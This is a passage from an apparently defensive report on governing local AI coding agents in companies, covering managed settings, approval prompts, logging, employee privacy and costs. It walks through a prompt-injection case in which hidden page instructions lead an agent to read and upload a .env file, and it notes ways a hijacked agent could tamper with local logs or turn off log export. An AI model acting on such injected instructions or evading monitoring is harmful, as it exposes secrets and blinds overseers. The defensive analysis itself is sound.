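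Managed settings let administrators lock an agent's configuration. Claude Code reads them from a protected location, and they override user and project settings. For example, they can disable the mode that skips permission prompts. Companies should also check which settings apply inside WSL, because an employee can usually become administrator of that Linux system without special rights in Windows.

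The managed settings can also restrict Claude Code to a list of permitted MCP servers. A rule can identify a server by its name, its web address or the command that starts it. Names are the weakest choice because users can give any server a permitted name. A command is better, but if it downloads the latest version of a package each time, a harmful update would still match the rule. The command should specify a version that someone has reviewed.

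An MCP list controls only one way to add tools. If the agent can run shell commands, it may be able to start the same program directly or write a script that contacts the same service. The list still helps guard against casual installation of servers by employees, and against servers with hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent.

### Adding the agent's settings to the device check

Rose and colleagues want companies to evaluate a device's security whenever it requests a resource. Existing checks typically cover the operating system version, disk encryption and whether EDR is running. A laptop can pass all these checks while an agent on it approves its own actions and uses an MCP server that nobody has reviewed.

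A company could add the agent's configuration to the check. Defender's inventory contains much of this information, although Shteinberg describes using it for searches and alerts, not access decisions. On Windows, Microsoft Intune lets administrators add their own scripts to its compliance checks, so a script could test whether the agent's managed settings are in place.

*Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the identity company Okta is working with Amazon's cloud division and CrowdStrike to combine identity signals with controls on running agents.

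Such checks have two practical problems. They usually run at intervals, so an agent's settings could change just after the laptop passes. Because the result applies to the whole device, one badly configured agent could also lock the employee out of everything. Blocking access only to sensitive resources and telling the employee which setting to correct would be more proportionate.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

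Zero trust can also require a new sign-in or approval before a risky action. In Rose and colleagues' model, a policy can require this after a set time, when a user requests a new resource or modifies one, or when something unusual happens. Amazon's cloud can require a recent second factor before actions that an administrator chooses. GitHub can block code from a protected branch until another person approves it.

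The common objection is that people approve prompts without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on sign-in systems in which attackers send approval requests to a user's phone until the user accepts one. An agent that asks too often can create the same habit without any attacker. The approval then provides neither protection nor good evidence that the employee agreed to the action.

The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported fits this objection but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests were presumably harmless. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to insert harmful requests among the others and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

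One response is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. For a developer who runs seven agent sessions a day with ten prompts each, that would cut the daily total from 70 to about 11. People probably read 11 prompts more carefully than 70, although Anthropic's figures don't measure that.

Another option is to approve a plan instead of each step. NIST mentions "flight plans", which set out an agent's actions for approval and could reduce fatigue. In the .env example, the developer might approve a plan to fetch the documentation and answer a question. A request to read the .env file would fall outside this plan and trigger a prompt. The developer would be more likely to notice it because it would be the only prompt in the session. This depends on ordinary code enforcing the plan, since a hijacked model can't be trusted to follow it.

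The approval prompt should show the actual command or request rather than the model's description of it, because a hijacked model can describe a theft as a routine check. For the riskiest actions, the prompt should appear on a separate device or go to a second person. A colleague who receives two such requests a week has less reason to approve them automatically.

Agents can also misuse elicitation, an MCP feature through which the user can be asked for more information during a task. NIST warns that such a request could be for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, and employees should treat any request for such information as suspicious.

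For most companies, approvals work best as a small addition to narrow permissions. If an agent's token can't delete the live database, nobody has to judge correctly whether to approve the deletion.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a practical project on identifying and authorising agents, delegating access to them, logging their actions and tracking the data they use. The project would draw on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and the zero-trust model. It would begin with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

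Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November, that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned then. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and the center now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

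On 27 October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It had completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026). Those guidelines apply to tokens in general, and KPMG noted when the draft came out that additional guidance tailored to AI agents would follow.

A separate NIST project will adapt SP 800-53, the agency's large catalogue of security controls, to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, each a selection of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. One is for single agents and another is for several agents working together. By late October, NIST had released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent overlay. Organisations that base their security on SP 800-53 still have to work out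 for themselves how its general controls apply to an agent on a laptop.

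## Logs and monitoring

When an agent leaks secrets from a laptop, an investigator has to find out who instructed the agent, what they asked for, what the agent read and did, whose authority it acted on, and what left the device. EDR, hooks and access controls each record part of this. The company has to start collecting these records before an incident, because it can't recreate most of them afterwards.

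### The fields an investigator needs

An investigator needs the user, device, session and prompt text to find out who asked for what. The tool calls, with their arguments and results, show what the agent did. The investigator also needs the agent's name and version, because defaults and bugs differ between versions, and needs to know who or what approved each action, where any data went, and when each event happened.

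Four sources can supply these fields. The operating system's log records sign-ins and, if an administrator turns this on, each program that starts. EDR adds file and network activity. An agent's event export is a stream of records that the agent program sends to the company as it works. A provider transcript is the model provider's copy of the conversation.

The table shows what these sources provide for Claude Code. It draws on Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* and event export guide. "Optional" means an administrator has to turn the field on.

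| Field | Operating system and EDR | Event export | Provider transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Account on the laptop | Email address, if the user signed in with a Claude account | User ID and usually email address |
| Device | Device name | Installation ID | No |
| Agent and version | Program file | Yes | Product only |
| Session | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | No | Optional | Yes |
| Tool call and arguments | Only the resulting processes, files and connections | Tool type, with arguments optional | Yes |
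| Approval | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Effects on the device | Success and size, with content optional | Text |
| Destination | Address of the connection | Only if the arguments contain it | Only if the arguments contain it |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Time of the model request |

Approvals appear only in the event export, and only the first column can confirm that a connection took place. For a home-made agent, the investigator may have only the data in the first column.

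Claude Code's documented fields identify the installation, the operating system and the processor type, but not the laptop's name. This makes it harder to match an event with an EDR record. Anthropic lets companies add their own fields to every event, so an MDM service could set one to the device name.

### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code can export its activity records using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such records from programs to a central system. The export is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, Claude Code sends events about every five seconds to a collector, a server that can forward them to the SIEM.

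One prompt can produce many events. If the agent runs a shell command, separate events record the model request, the permission decision and the result. They share a prompt ID, so an analyst can find every event that followed from one prompt. Anthropic's *Monitoring* also lists events for sign-ins, MCP servers that connect or fail, hooks that block an action, and changes in permission mode. Claude Code only sends the events, so the company has to write its own rules for raising alerts.

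By default, the events leave out most content. Several settings add it:

| Content setting | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| None | Prompt length, type of tool, success, duration and source of approval |
| User prompts | The text of prompts, and of the model's replies unless another setting excludes them |
| Tool details | Commands, file paths, web addresses and the names of MCP servers |
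| Tool content | File contents, command output and web pages, up to 60 KB each by default |
| Raw requests and replies | The whole conversation, repeated with every request to the model |

The tool content setting also requires tracing, a beta feature that links each prompt to the actions it triggered.

Tool details are the most valuable of these for security work. Without them, the .env theft would appear as a page fetch, a file read and a shell command, with no web address, file name or command text. But Claude Code exports shell commands in full, including any passwords in them.

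In the approval field, the value "user_temporary" means that the user approved the action at a prompt. The value "config" usually means that the agent program decided without asking. The reason could be company policy, the developer's own settings, the permission mode or an approval from earlier in the session. The event doesn't show which, so an analyst can't assume that the company authorised every "config" decision.

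The events also lack the user's identity if Claude Code connects with an API key or through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock. They contain only an installation ID and a session ID, so the company has to add the employee's name through the managed settings or a program that starts Claude Code.

### Cowork's settings and what it always sends

Claude Cowork has its own OpenTelemetry settings, available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. They don't apply to Claude Code, even when an employee uses Claude Code inside the same desktop app. A company that configures only the Cowork settings will receive no Claude Code events.

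An administrator enters the collector's address in Anthropic's console, but uses the otlpContentCapture setting on each device to control whether the app sends prompts, replies and tool details. If nobody sets it, current versions of the app send only metadata, which is information about each action without its content.

Some older versions send content when the setting is absent. This probably explains why Niemi wrote in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Cowork includes prompts and tool details by default. Anthropic advises administrators to set the value to an empty list, `[]`, to ensure that they receive only metadata. An empty string doesn't work, because the app treats it as an absent setting.

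Even the metadata can be sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages regardless of the content setting. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" may reveal more than the company intended, and an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. The collector can remove these fields before they reach the SIEM.

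The content setting also doesn't apply to scheduled tasks in the cloud or to sessions that begin on the web or in the mobile app, which send only metadata.

### How Codex compares

OpenAI's Codex also supports OpenTelemetry and records permission decisions. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a query that lists every shell command a user approved in the past day. The same query wouldn't work for Claude Code, because Codex logs the decision as "approved" and the tool as "shell_exec", while Claude Code logs them as "accept" and "Bash". A company that uses both agents should convert these to a single set of names before writing its alert rules.

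Vaughan argues that these records let an organisation prove that every shell command that ran had either a matching approval rule or a human click. This overstates what a log produced by the agent program itself can show, because an approved command can start a script that runs many others without a separate decision.

### How Anthropic's transcripts came to cover Cowork

Anthropic's Compliance API lets Enterprise customers retrieve records of how their employees use Claude, but it didn't initially cover Cowork. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic excluded Cowork from its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports, and told customers, "Do not use Cowork for regulated workloads." MintMCP sells a gateway that records agents' MCP calls, so it stood to benefit from the gap, but it was quoting Anthropic's position.

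In spring 2026, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced events for tool calls, file access and approvals. The events carried a user ID that customers could match with Compliance API records. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) reports that on 11 August Anthropic made it possible to retrieve transcripts of local sessions.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described this as a beta for Enterprise customers, and an Anthropic support page also lists it as in beta. The developer documentation for session transcripts doesn't use that label, so customers should confirm the status with Anthropic. MintMCP's page and others like it are out of date, and a company that relies on them could wrongly conclude that no transcripts exist.

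Several kinds of session remain outside the transcripts:

- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console
- Claude Code sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud
- local sessions under a zero data retention agreement

Anthropic records local sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API turned on and the employee is signed in with an Enterprise account. If an employee switches to a personal account, the customer gets no transcript. If the customer turns on the API only after an incident, Anthropic can't provide transcripts from before then.

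Anthropic creates each transcript from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the laptop. The transcript contains prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of their results. It omits the model's private reasoning, the system prompt and the configuration of MCP servers. By default, it cuts each tool input and text result at 10,000 bytes, but the customer can request up to about 1 MiB. An investigator should request the larger size because hidden instructions may be near the end of a long page.

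Anthropic warns that a local transcript records the exchange with Claude but doesn't establish what happened on the laptop. If an agent runs a script that uploads a file without printing anything, the transcript contains the command that started the script but no record of the upload.

### The .env theft as a joined timeline

Suppose the .env theft happens in Claude Code's manual mode, with logging of tool details and prompts turned on. The times below are invented, but each source could provide the information beside it.

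| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | The developer asks how to set a timeout in a software library | Event export and transcript |
| 10:14:06 | The agent fetches the documentation page | Event export and transcript |
| 10:14:08 | The page's text, with the hidden instructions, goes to the model | Transcript |
| 10:14:11 | The agent reads .env | Event export for the path, transcript for the contents |
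| 10:14:19 | The developer approves a command that posts the file | Event export |
| 10:14:20 | A shell starts curl, which connects to an unfamiliar address | EDR |
| 10:14:21 | The command finishes without an error | Event export |

An investigator could build this timeline backwards from the connection:

1. EDR gives the device, the time and the command line of the program that connected.
2. A search of the event export for the same command at about the same time finds the tool call, along with its session and prompt IDs.
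3. The prompt ID brings up the developer's question and the agent's other actions.
4. The user ID and the time identify the transcript, and the ID of the tool call should locate the exact place in it. The hidden instructions are in the page that the agent fetched earlier.

With the joined record, an investigator can answer questions that no single source could settle. From the EDR data alone, the connection might look like a developer testing a web service. The event export shows that the developer approved the upload, and the transcript suggests why the agent proposed it. None of these sources shows whether the developer read the command before approving it.

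Timestamps are the least reliable part of the join. Anthropic assigns the same timestamp to all the messages it reconstructs from one model request, and its server clocks may not match the laptop's to the second. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts when a user resumes a session. Analysts should therefore match records by ID where they can, and use the event numbers only to order events with the same timestamp.

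For Cowork, the EDR record might be missing. Anthropic says Cowork runs code either in a virtual machine on the laptop or in Anthropic's cloud. EDR on the laptop can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and a cloud session may leave no trace on the laptop. A proxy log could show the network destination for sessions in the virtual machine.

### Log volume for 50 users

Few published figures exist for how much data agents' logs contain, so an estimate has to rest mostly on assumptions:

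- All 50 people use an agent on each of 22 working days a month, and each runs seven sessions a day. That makes 350 sessions a day.
- A session has three prompts and 28.5 tool calls, which is the average per task in Li and colleagues' benchmark.
- The model requests one tool at a time and answers each prompt at the end, so a session has 31.5 model requests.
- Each tool call produces two events, each model request two and each prompt one. With seven others, mostly from the start of the session, the total is 130 events.
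- An event without content takes up 1 KB. Content adds 1 KB to each tool event, prompt and reply.
- In the transcript, a tool result averages 8 KB, while each tool input, prompt and reply averages 1 KB.
- The first model request contains 80 KB of instructions and tool descriptions, and later requests grow with the conversation to an overall average of 225 KB.

| What the company collects | Per session | Per day | Per month |
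|---|---|---|---|
| Events without content | 130 KB | 46 MB | 1 GB |
| Events with prompts, replies and tool details | 222 KB | 78 MB | 1.7 GB |
| Complete transcripts | 291 KB | 102 MB | 2.2 GB |
| Raw requests to the model, cut at 60 KB | 1.9 MB | 660 MB | 15 GB |
| Raw requests to the model in full | 7.1 MB | 2.5 GB | 55 GB |

Raw requests take up so much space because each one repeats the conversation so far. Doubling the length of a session roughly doubles the size of its transcript but can nearly quadruple the total size of its raw requests. Transcripts contain most of the same information, so a company that has them rarely needs the raw requests as well.

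The number of sessions used for the table could easily be too high. Uber's system processes over 10,000 sessions a day and has reached over 7,200 devices, or about 1.4 sessions per device per day. At that rate, 50 users would run about 70 sessions a day, and every figure in the table would fall by four fifths. But Uber's device count includes every device the system has ever reached, so active users probably run more than 1.4 sessions a day.

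EDR records could take up more space than the agent's events. If we also assume that each laptop produces 50 MB of EDR data a day, sending all of it to the SIEM would add 2.5 GB a day. A company can avoid sending most of this data by leaving the full EDR record with the EDR vendor and forwarding only alerts and the activity of agents' processes.

Vaughan suggests keeping a random 10% of the records for routine monitoring in a team of 50 engineers. That may be enough to study usage, but it's a poor choice for security. If an attack takes place in only one session and the company keeps one session in ten, it has a 90% chance of losing the record of the attack. The full records take up only 1.7 GB a month, so a company of this size has little reason to take that risk.

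### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Claude Code saves transcripts on the laptop as plain text and keeps them for 30 days by default. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, part of an open-source monitoring project, uses these files as its main source because they contain prompts, tool inputs and tool results in full. The transcripts are useful for finding faults but weak as evidence, since a hijacked agent can alter them.

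Events are safer once they reach a central store. Vaughan recommends write-once storage, such as a locked Amazon S3 bucket, where nobody can alter a record until its retention period ends. This protects only the events that reach the store, and an attacker who stops the agent program at the right moment could prevent up to five seconds of events from leaving the laptop.

Claude Code needs a credential to send events to the collector, and because it runs under the employee's account, a hijacked agent can probably read that credential. The credential should therefore permit sending events but not reading or deleting them. An attacker could still use it to send false events, so an investigator should check important events against EDR records or the transcript. Anthropic's transcripts offer some protection against false entries because they mark any earlier reply supplied by the agent program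 that Anthropic couldn't match to its own records.

Administrators need to specify both the log collector's address and the export type in managed settings. If managed settings specify the address, Claude Code removes any conflicting address a developer has set. But unless they also specify the export type, a developer or a settings file in a project folder can turn off log export. Someone who publishes a malicious project could include such a file to turn off the export before the attack begins.

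A company also needs an alert for missing records. For an agent such as Claude Code, it is better to raise the alert when EDR shows that the agent is running but no events arrive from it. The missing-report warning that Canale and Soulis suggest works for a scanner that runs every hour, but an agent sends nothing while its user is on holiday.

Most such gaps in the logs will probably have innocent causes. For instance, some companies use a script to supply the collector's credential, and all exports stop if the script fails. In June, Anthropic warned that Cowork's events would disappear without an error if a company's network rules blocked the collector. Cowork now adds the collector to the permitted list automatically. After each change, an administrator can test the export by submitting a prompt and checking that the event arrives.

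A company that copies transcripts from the Compliance API can also lose records because new activity takes a short time to appear there. If a program retrieves only sessions that have changed since its last run, it can permanently miss one that Anthropic was still processing. Anthropic advises customers to set each search to cover activity from a few minutes before the previous run and remove the duplicates.

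### Secrets in the logs

Logging the .env theft creates more copies of the stolen secrets. The transcript contains the file's contents, and Anthropic doesn't mask credentials or personal data in transcripts. If the upload command included a key, the event export contains that key too. Anyone who can search the SIEM could find keys to systems they aren't allowed to use.

A collector can look for secrets before it forwards an event, using the same patterns and entropy tests as DLP. It could replace each secret with a code calculated from the secret and a private key. An analyst could then see that the same password appeared in two sessions without learning the password. A code calculated without the key would be less safe, because an attacker could calculate the codes for common passwords and look for a match.

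Redaction rules have to cover every field that can contain the text being removed. Recent versions of Claude Code put the prompt in two fields, "prompt" and "prompt_text", so a rule that removes only the first leaves a complete copy in the second. Redaction also has to happen before the records enter write-once storage, because nobody can remove a secret from it afterwards.

### How long to keep the records

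The default periods for Claude's records vary widely:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's files on the laptop | 30 days, unless someone changes the setting |
| Anthropic's transcripts of local sessions | Six years, or the customer's own period |
| Compliance API's record of sign-ins and administrative actions | Six years |
| Exported events | As long as the company chooses |

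For customers that use Anthropic's settings for US health data, the local transcripts last at most 30 days.

A company needs to keep records for at least as long as it typically takes to discover an incident. Uber reportedly keeps its agent records for 13 months and restricts who can read them. For the 50 users in the estimate, 13 months of events with content would take up about 22 GB. The secrets and details of employees' work in the records are a stronger reason to delete them than the storage they use.

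A company doesn't need to keep all fields for the same period. It could keep metadata for a year and delete prompts after a month or two, unless it needs them for an investigation. Anthropic's settings are less flexible because the period for local transcripts follows the one for chats and applies to the whole organisation, so a short period also deletes employees' chat history. The shortest custom period is 30 days, according to Anthropic. Lengthening the period doesn't restore anything that has expired.

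### Employees' rights

Logs of agent sessions also record what people do at work, so in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting them. Canale and Soulis expect most employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems, although public authorities need another basis when they perform their official tasks. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Clicking "OK" on a monitoring notice shows that an employee was informed, not that they freely agreed.

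The employer may collect only what it needs for its stated purpose. Claude Code can export much more than a security team needs, including statistics on lines of code, code submissions and the time each person spends typing and reading. A security team can turn off these statistics and still receive events. But even a bare hourly list of active agents gradually shows when each person works.

The employer must also tell employees about the monitoring when it collects their data. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, GDPR requires an impact assessment that considers whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that they need an assessment for software that checks every laptop every hour, even though their own program never reads prompts. The case for an assessment is stronger if the software reads prompts.

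In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, the staff's elected representatives, before it introduces a way to monitor employees' activity. It must also tell employees about any tool that collects their personal information before the collection starts. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. Before turning on the log export, a French company should therefore decide what it will log, for how long and who may read the logs.

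Since 2022, New York State's Civil Rights Law has required private employers that monitor staff's email, calls or internet use to give each new employee written notice, obtain an acknowledgement and display the notice at work. Prompts to a remote model probably count as internet use. The law exempts some processes that maintain or protect computer systems, if they don't target individuals. That exemption would be hard to apply to transcripts filed under employees' names. Unlike GDPR, the law doesn't require an impact assessment or limit collection to what the employer needs.

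### When the log contains prompts

Prompts are more sensitive than most security records because people describe their circumstances in them. An employee might ask an agent to draft a sick note, a complaint about a manager or a message to a union representative. GDPR gives extra protection to data about health and trade union membership, and the employer may receive both unintentionally. Tool results can also contain personal data about customers, who have not seen the monitoring notice given to staff.

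The log also becomes more attractive to intruders, because a single account with access to it could expose source code, contracts and private conversations from the whole company. Managers may want to use the records too, for example to compare employees' performance. An employer that collected prompts for security would need to justify this use separately, and employees who expect it may move their work to personal accounts, which leave no company record.

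For most companies, the best arrangement is to export metadata and tool details for everyone and open transcripts only in response to an alert or complaint. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, retrieving session transcripts requires a key with a particular permission, while the API's activity feed contains no prompt text. Everyday monitoring tools can therefore use a key without that permission. A second key, which two people must agree to use, can open the transcripts, and the company should record each use and the reason for it.

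## Cost and workload for smaller teams

Licences are the most visible cost of these controls, but a small company also has to spend staff time on them. Somebody has to set up the software, adjust it when it blocks legitimate work, and read its alerts. Employees also lose time whenever a control interrupts their work. Log storage and automated analysis add a small cost. In rough budgets for companies of 25 and 150 people, this time costs more than twice as much as the licences.

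### Licences and the features tied to them

Microsoft is a convenient example because it sells most of these controls to small companies and publishes its prices. Microsoft 365 Business Premium, a package for companies with up to 300 employees, stays at $22 per user a month in the July 2026 price list. It includes office software, Defender for Business, Intune, and Entra ID Plan 1, which handles sign-ins and access rules.

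| Addition | Price per user a month | What it adds for controlling agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defender Suite | $10 | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, with agent discovery and runtime protection |
| Purview Suite | $10 | Endpoint DLP |
| Defender and Purview together | $15 | Both of the above |
| Entra Suite | $12 | Further zero-trust access controls |
| Agent 365 | $15 | Central management of agents |

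The first three prices come from Microsoft's page for small businesses and apply only to companies that already have Business Premium. Microsoft lists the Entra Suite separately. Claw Times gives the Agent 365 price and attributes it to Microsoft. schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365* lists Business Premium among the subscriptions that meet Agent 365's requirements.

The version of Defender in Business Premium isn't enough for agent discovery, which requires a Plan 2 licence according to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*. Miller's *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026) says runtime protection needs one too. Microsoft confirms that the $10 Defender Suite includes Plan 2. According to Appel, an Agent 365 licence also unlocks runtime protection, but it costs $5 more.

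However, Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) lists discovering AI on devices and blocking unsanctioned local agents among the features included in an ordinary Microsoft cloud subscription. The two accounts may refer to different features with similar names. Before buying anything for this purpose, a company should ask its reseller to confirm in writing what its current plan covers.

Buying Plan 2 only for the employees who use agents may not work well. Oryon, a reseller, advises companies with a mix of endpoint licences to move everyone to Plan 2 and then ask Microsoft to switch the whole organisation over. Buying Plan 2 without the rest of the Defender Suite may be cheaper. HBS's *Microsoft 365 Business Premium Gets Stronger* put Plan 2 alone at $62.40 per user a year in 2025, about half the price of the suite.

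Anthropic also limits some logging features to particular plans. According to *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, a post on the personal blog CodeNote, audit logs, the Compliance API and custom retention periods require Claude Enterprise, while the OpenTelemetry export also works on the Team plan. Enterprise plans bought online start at 20 seats, so a company with only ten Claude users would have to pay for ten unused seats to get session transcripts. The post says that upgrading gives no extra access to conversations, but it predates the transcripts Anthropic introduced in August.

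CodeNote also suggests gateways for recording prompts without Enterprise, and mentions that one of them, Helicone, is free for up to 10,000 requests a month. But ten people who each run seven sessions a day, with about 31 model requests per session, would send almost 50,000 a month.

### Who handles security in a small company

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 2,112 businesses. In UK statistics, a company with 25 employees normally counts as small and one with 150 as medium.

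| Share of businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review their direct suppliers' security risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Small businesses most often gave the main responsibility for security to a general or office manager (26%), and very few had someone in an IT role. Even among medium businesses, only 27% named an IT director, manager, technician or administrator. Many small companies therefore depend on a supplier whose security they have never reviewed.

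Among businesses of all sizes, 73% restricted administrator rights, 47% required a second factor at sign-in for at least some systems, and 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year. The survey's list of technical controls doesn't include EDR or DLP, so the survey doesn't measure how many small companies have them.

About a fifth of businesses had adopted some AI tools when DSIT surveyed them between August and December 2025, and adoption is probably higher now. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to.

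### The hours that alerts take

Uber's researchers don't report how long an alert takes to review, so an estimate for a small company has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that ten employees use agents, that their sessions produce one alert a day, and that each alert takes 15 minutes to review. Over 264 working days, the time needed is

1 × 15/60 × 264 = 66 hours a year.

If about half of the alerts are false, as at Uber, 33 of those hours go on harmless sessions.

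Ten people who each run seven sessions a day could plausibly generate one alert a day. At that volume, Uber's ADR without its triage stage would raise about one false alert every two days, and an equal number of real alerts would bring the total to about one a day. Most of the real alerts would probably be for exposed credentials, which should become rarer as employees learn not to paste keys into prompts. The 15 minutes cover only working out what happened, and replacing an exposed key takes extra time.

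A less accurate detector would overwhelm a team of this size. The file-comparison tool AIDE would produce an estimated 37 false alerts a day, and reviewing them would take more than nine hours, more than a full-time job. The more selective CART would produce three or four a day, which would still take almost an hour to review.

Smaller teams may also lack the skills to interpret alerts. An office manager can't easily tell whether a PowerShell command is a normal part of building a program, and may have to ask the developer who started the session. If only one person reads the alerts, they go unread when that person is on holiday.

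### Why automated analysis is the cheap part

Having a language model analyse sessions costs far less than having a person review the results. Li and colleagues report that ADR cost $0.024 per benchmark task. If 50 laptops each run 1.4 sessions a day, roughly Uber's average, and a session costs the same as a benchmark task, a year of analysis costs

50 × 1.4 × 365 × $0.024 ≈ $613.

At seven sessions per working day, it would cost about $2,200. Long sessions on a large codebase would probably cost more than a benchmark task, but the bill would be modest even at three times the price.

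The choice of detector makes a big difference. LlamaFirewall cost $0.459 per task on the same benchmark and found far fewer attacks. At Uber's rate, that cost would come to about $11,700 a year for the 50 laptops.

Removing ADR's triage stage would cost much more in staff time than in model fees. At $0.031 per task, the yearly fees for the 50 laptops would rise by about $180, and the detector would probably find more attacks. But it would also raise almost 200 more false alerts a year if the benchmark's false positive rate held. Reviewing them would cost about $2,900, at 15 minutes each and $60 an hour.

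The code for ADR's sensor and detector is public, so a company could use them without buying a product. But someone would have to install and maintain them, which rules them out for most companies without an IT team.

### Budgets for 25 and 150 employees

The budgets rest on these assumptions:

- The company already has Business Premium and buys the Defender and Purview suites for every employee at $15 a month.
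- Four in ten employees use an agent, so there are 10 users in the smaller company and 60 in the larger one. Each runs seven sessions on each of 264 working days.
- Every ten agent users produce one alert a day. An alert takes 15 minutes to review, and half of the alerts are false.
- Setup takes 40 hours in the smaller company and 80 in the larger one. Tuning and exceptions take two and eight hours a month.
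- Each agent user loses two minutes a day to blocked connections, warnings and requests for exceptions.
- An hour of anyone's time costs $60.
- Each agent user produces 34 MB of logs a month, including prompts and tool details. The central store charges $5 per GB, and a small server for the log collector costs $25 a month.
- Automated analysis costs $0.024 per session.

The suite price comes from Microsoft, and the analysis price from ADR's benchmark. The log volume follows from the earlier estimate for 50 users. The other figures are illustrative, and a company should replace them with its own.

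| Cost | 25 employees | 150 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $4,500 | $27,000 |
| Setup, in the first year only | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| Tuning and exceptions | $1,440 | $5,760 |
| Alert review | $3,960 | $23,760 |
| Log storage | $320 | $420 |
| Automated analysis | $440 | $2,660 |
| Staff time lost | $5,280 | $31,680 |
| First-year total | $18,340 | $96,080 |

The totals are about $730 per employee in the smaller company and $640 in the larger one. Setup, tuning and alert review together take 130 hours in the smaller company's first year, or two and a half hours a week. The larger company needs 572 hours, or 11 hours a week, which is a substantial part of one person's job.

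Automated analysis and log storage together account for less than 5% of either budget. Lost staff time is the largest and least certain item in both. One more minute lost per agent user per day would add $2,640 to the smaller budget and $15,840 to the larger one.

A well-configured sandbox may recover some of this time. If it cuts a developer's permission prompts from 70 a day to 11, as in the earlier example, and each prompt takes two seconds to approve, the developer saves about two minutes a day. That would cancel out the assumed loss, but only for people who would otherwise approve prompts by hand.

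Setup can involve fiddly work that a price list doesn't show. In June, administrators following Microsoft's instructions for testing runtime protection had to switch each device to beta updates, run the same update command three times and check the version number. After setup, someone still has to keep the list of approved agents current and decide which blocked connections to permit.

A company on the $14 Business Standard package would first have to upgrade to Business Premium, which would add $2,400 a year for 25 employees and $14,400 for 150. The budgets also leave out the agents' subscriptions, the Entra Suite, legal advice on monitoring staff, and the cost of responding to an incident.

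### What governments ask of small organisations

Guidance for small businesses recommends much less than the full set of controls. Australia's national cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, produced a guide to AI with its New Zealand counterpart and an Australian small business association. It recommends that companies set rules on what staff may share with AI tools, check how vendors handle data, train employees and have people verify important outputs. Its nine-point checklist includes knowing whether the vendor trains models on the company's data and what to do after an incident, but the guide doesn't call for EDR or DLP.

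But that guide covers cloud-based AI tools, such as chatbots, and a local agent that can run commands is riskier. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, is stricter. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and calls governance, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites." It also asks for minimal permissions, sandboxes, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested incident response plan. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but New Business, a publication for small firms, reprinted a summary of it by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

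DIGIT reports that the NCSC's advice on that guidance is that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. On 20 August, the NCSC published further practical advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as interim, pending formal guidance. According to DIGIT, this advice includes always running agents in sandboxes. It is for small and medium organisations as well as large ones, according to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

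Small companies in the UK can also follow Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. It doesn't deal with agents' prompts or tool calls, but restricting users' access also restricts agents that run under their accounts. In the DSIT survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, but only 5% said they held the certificate.

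### Ways to reduce the burden

A small company can hand some of the work to others or choose an arrangement that needs less of it.

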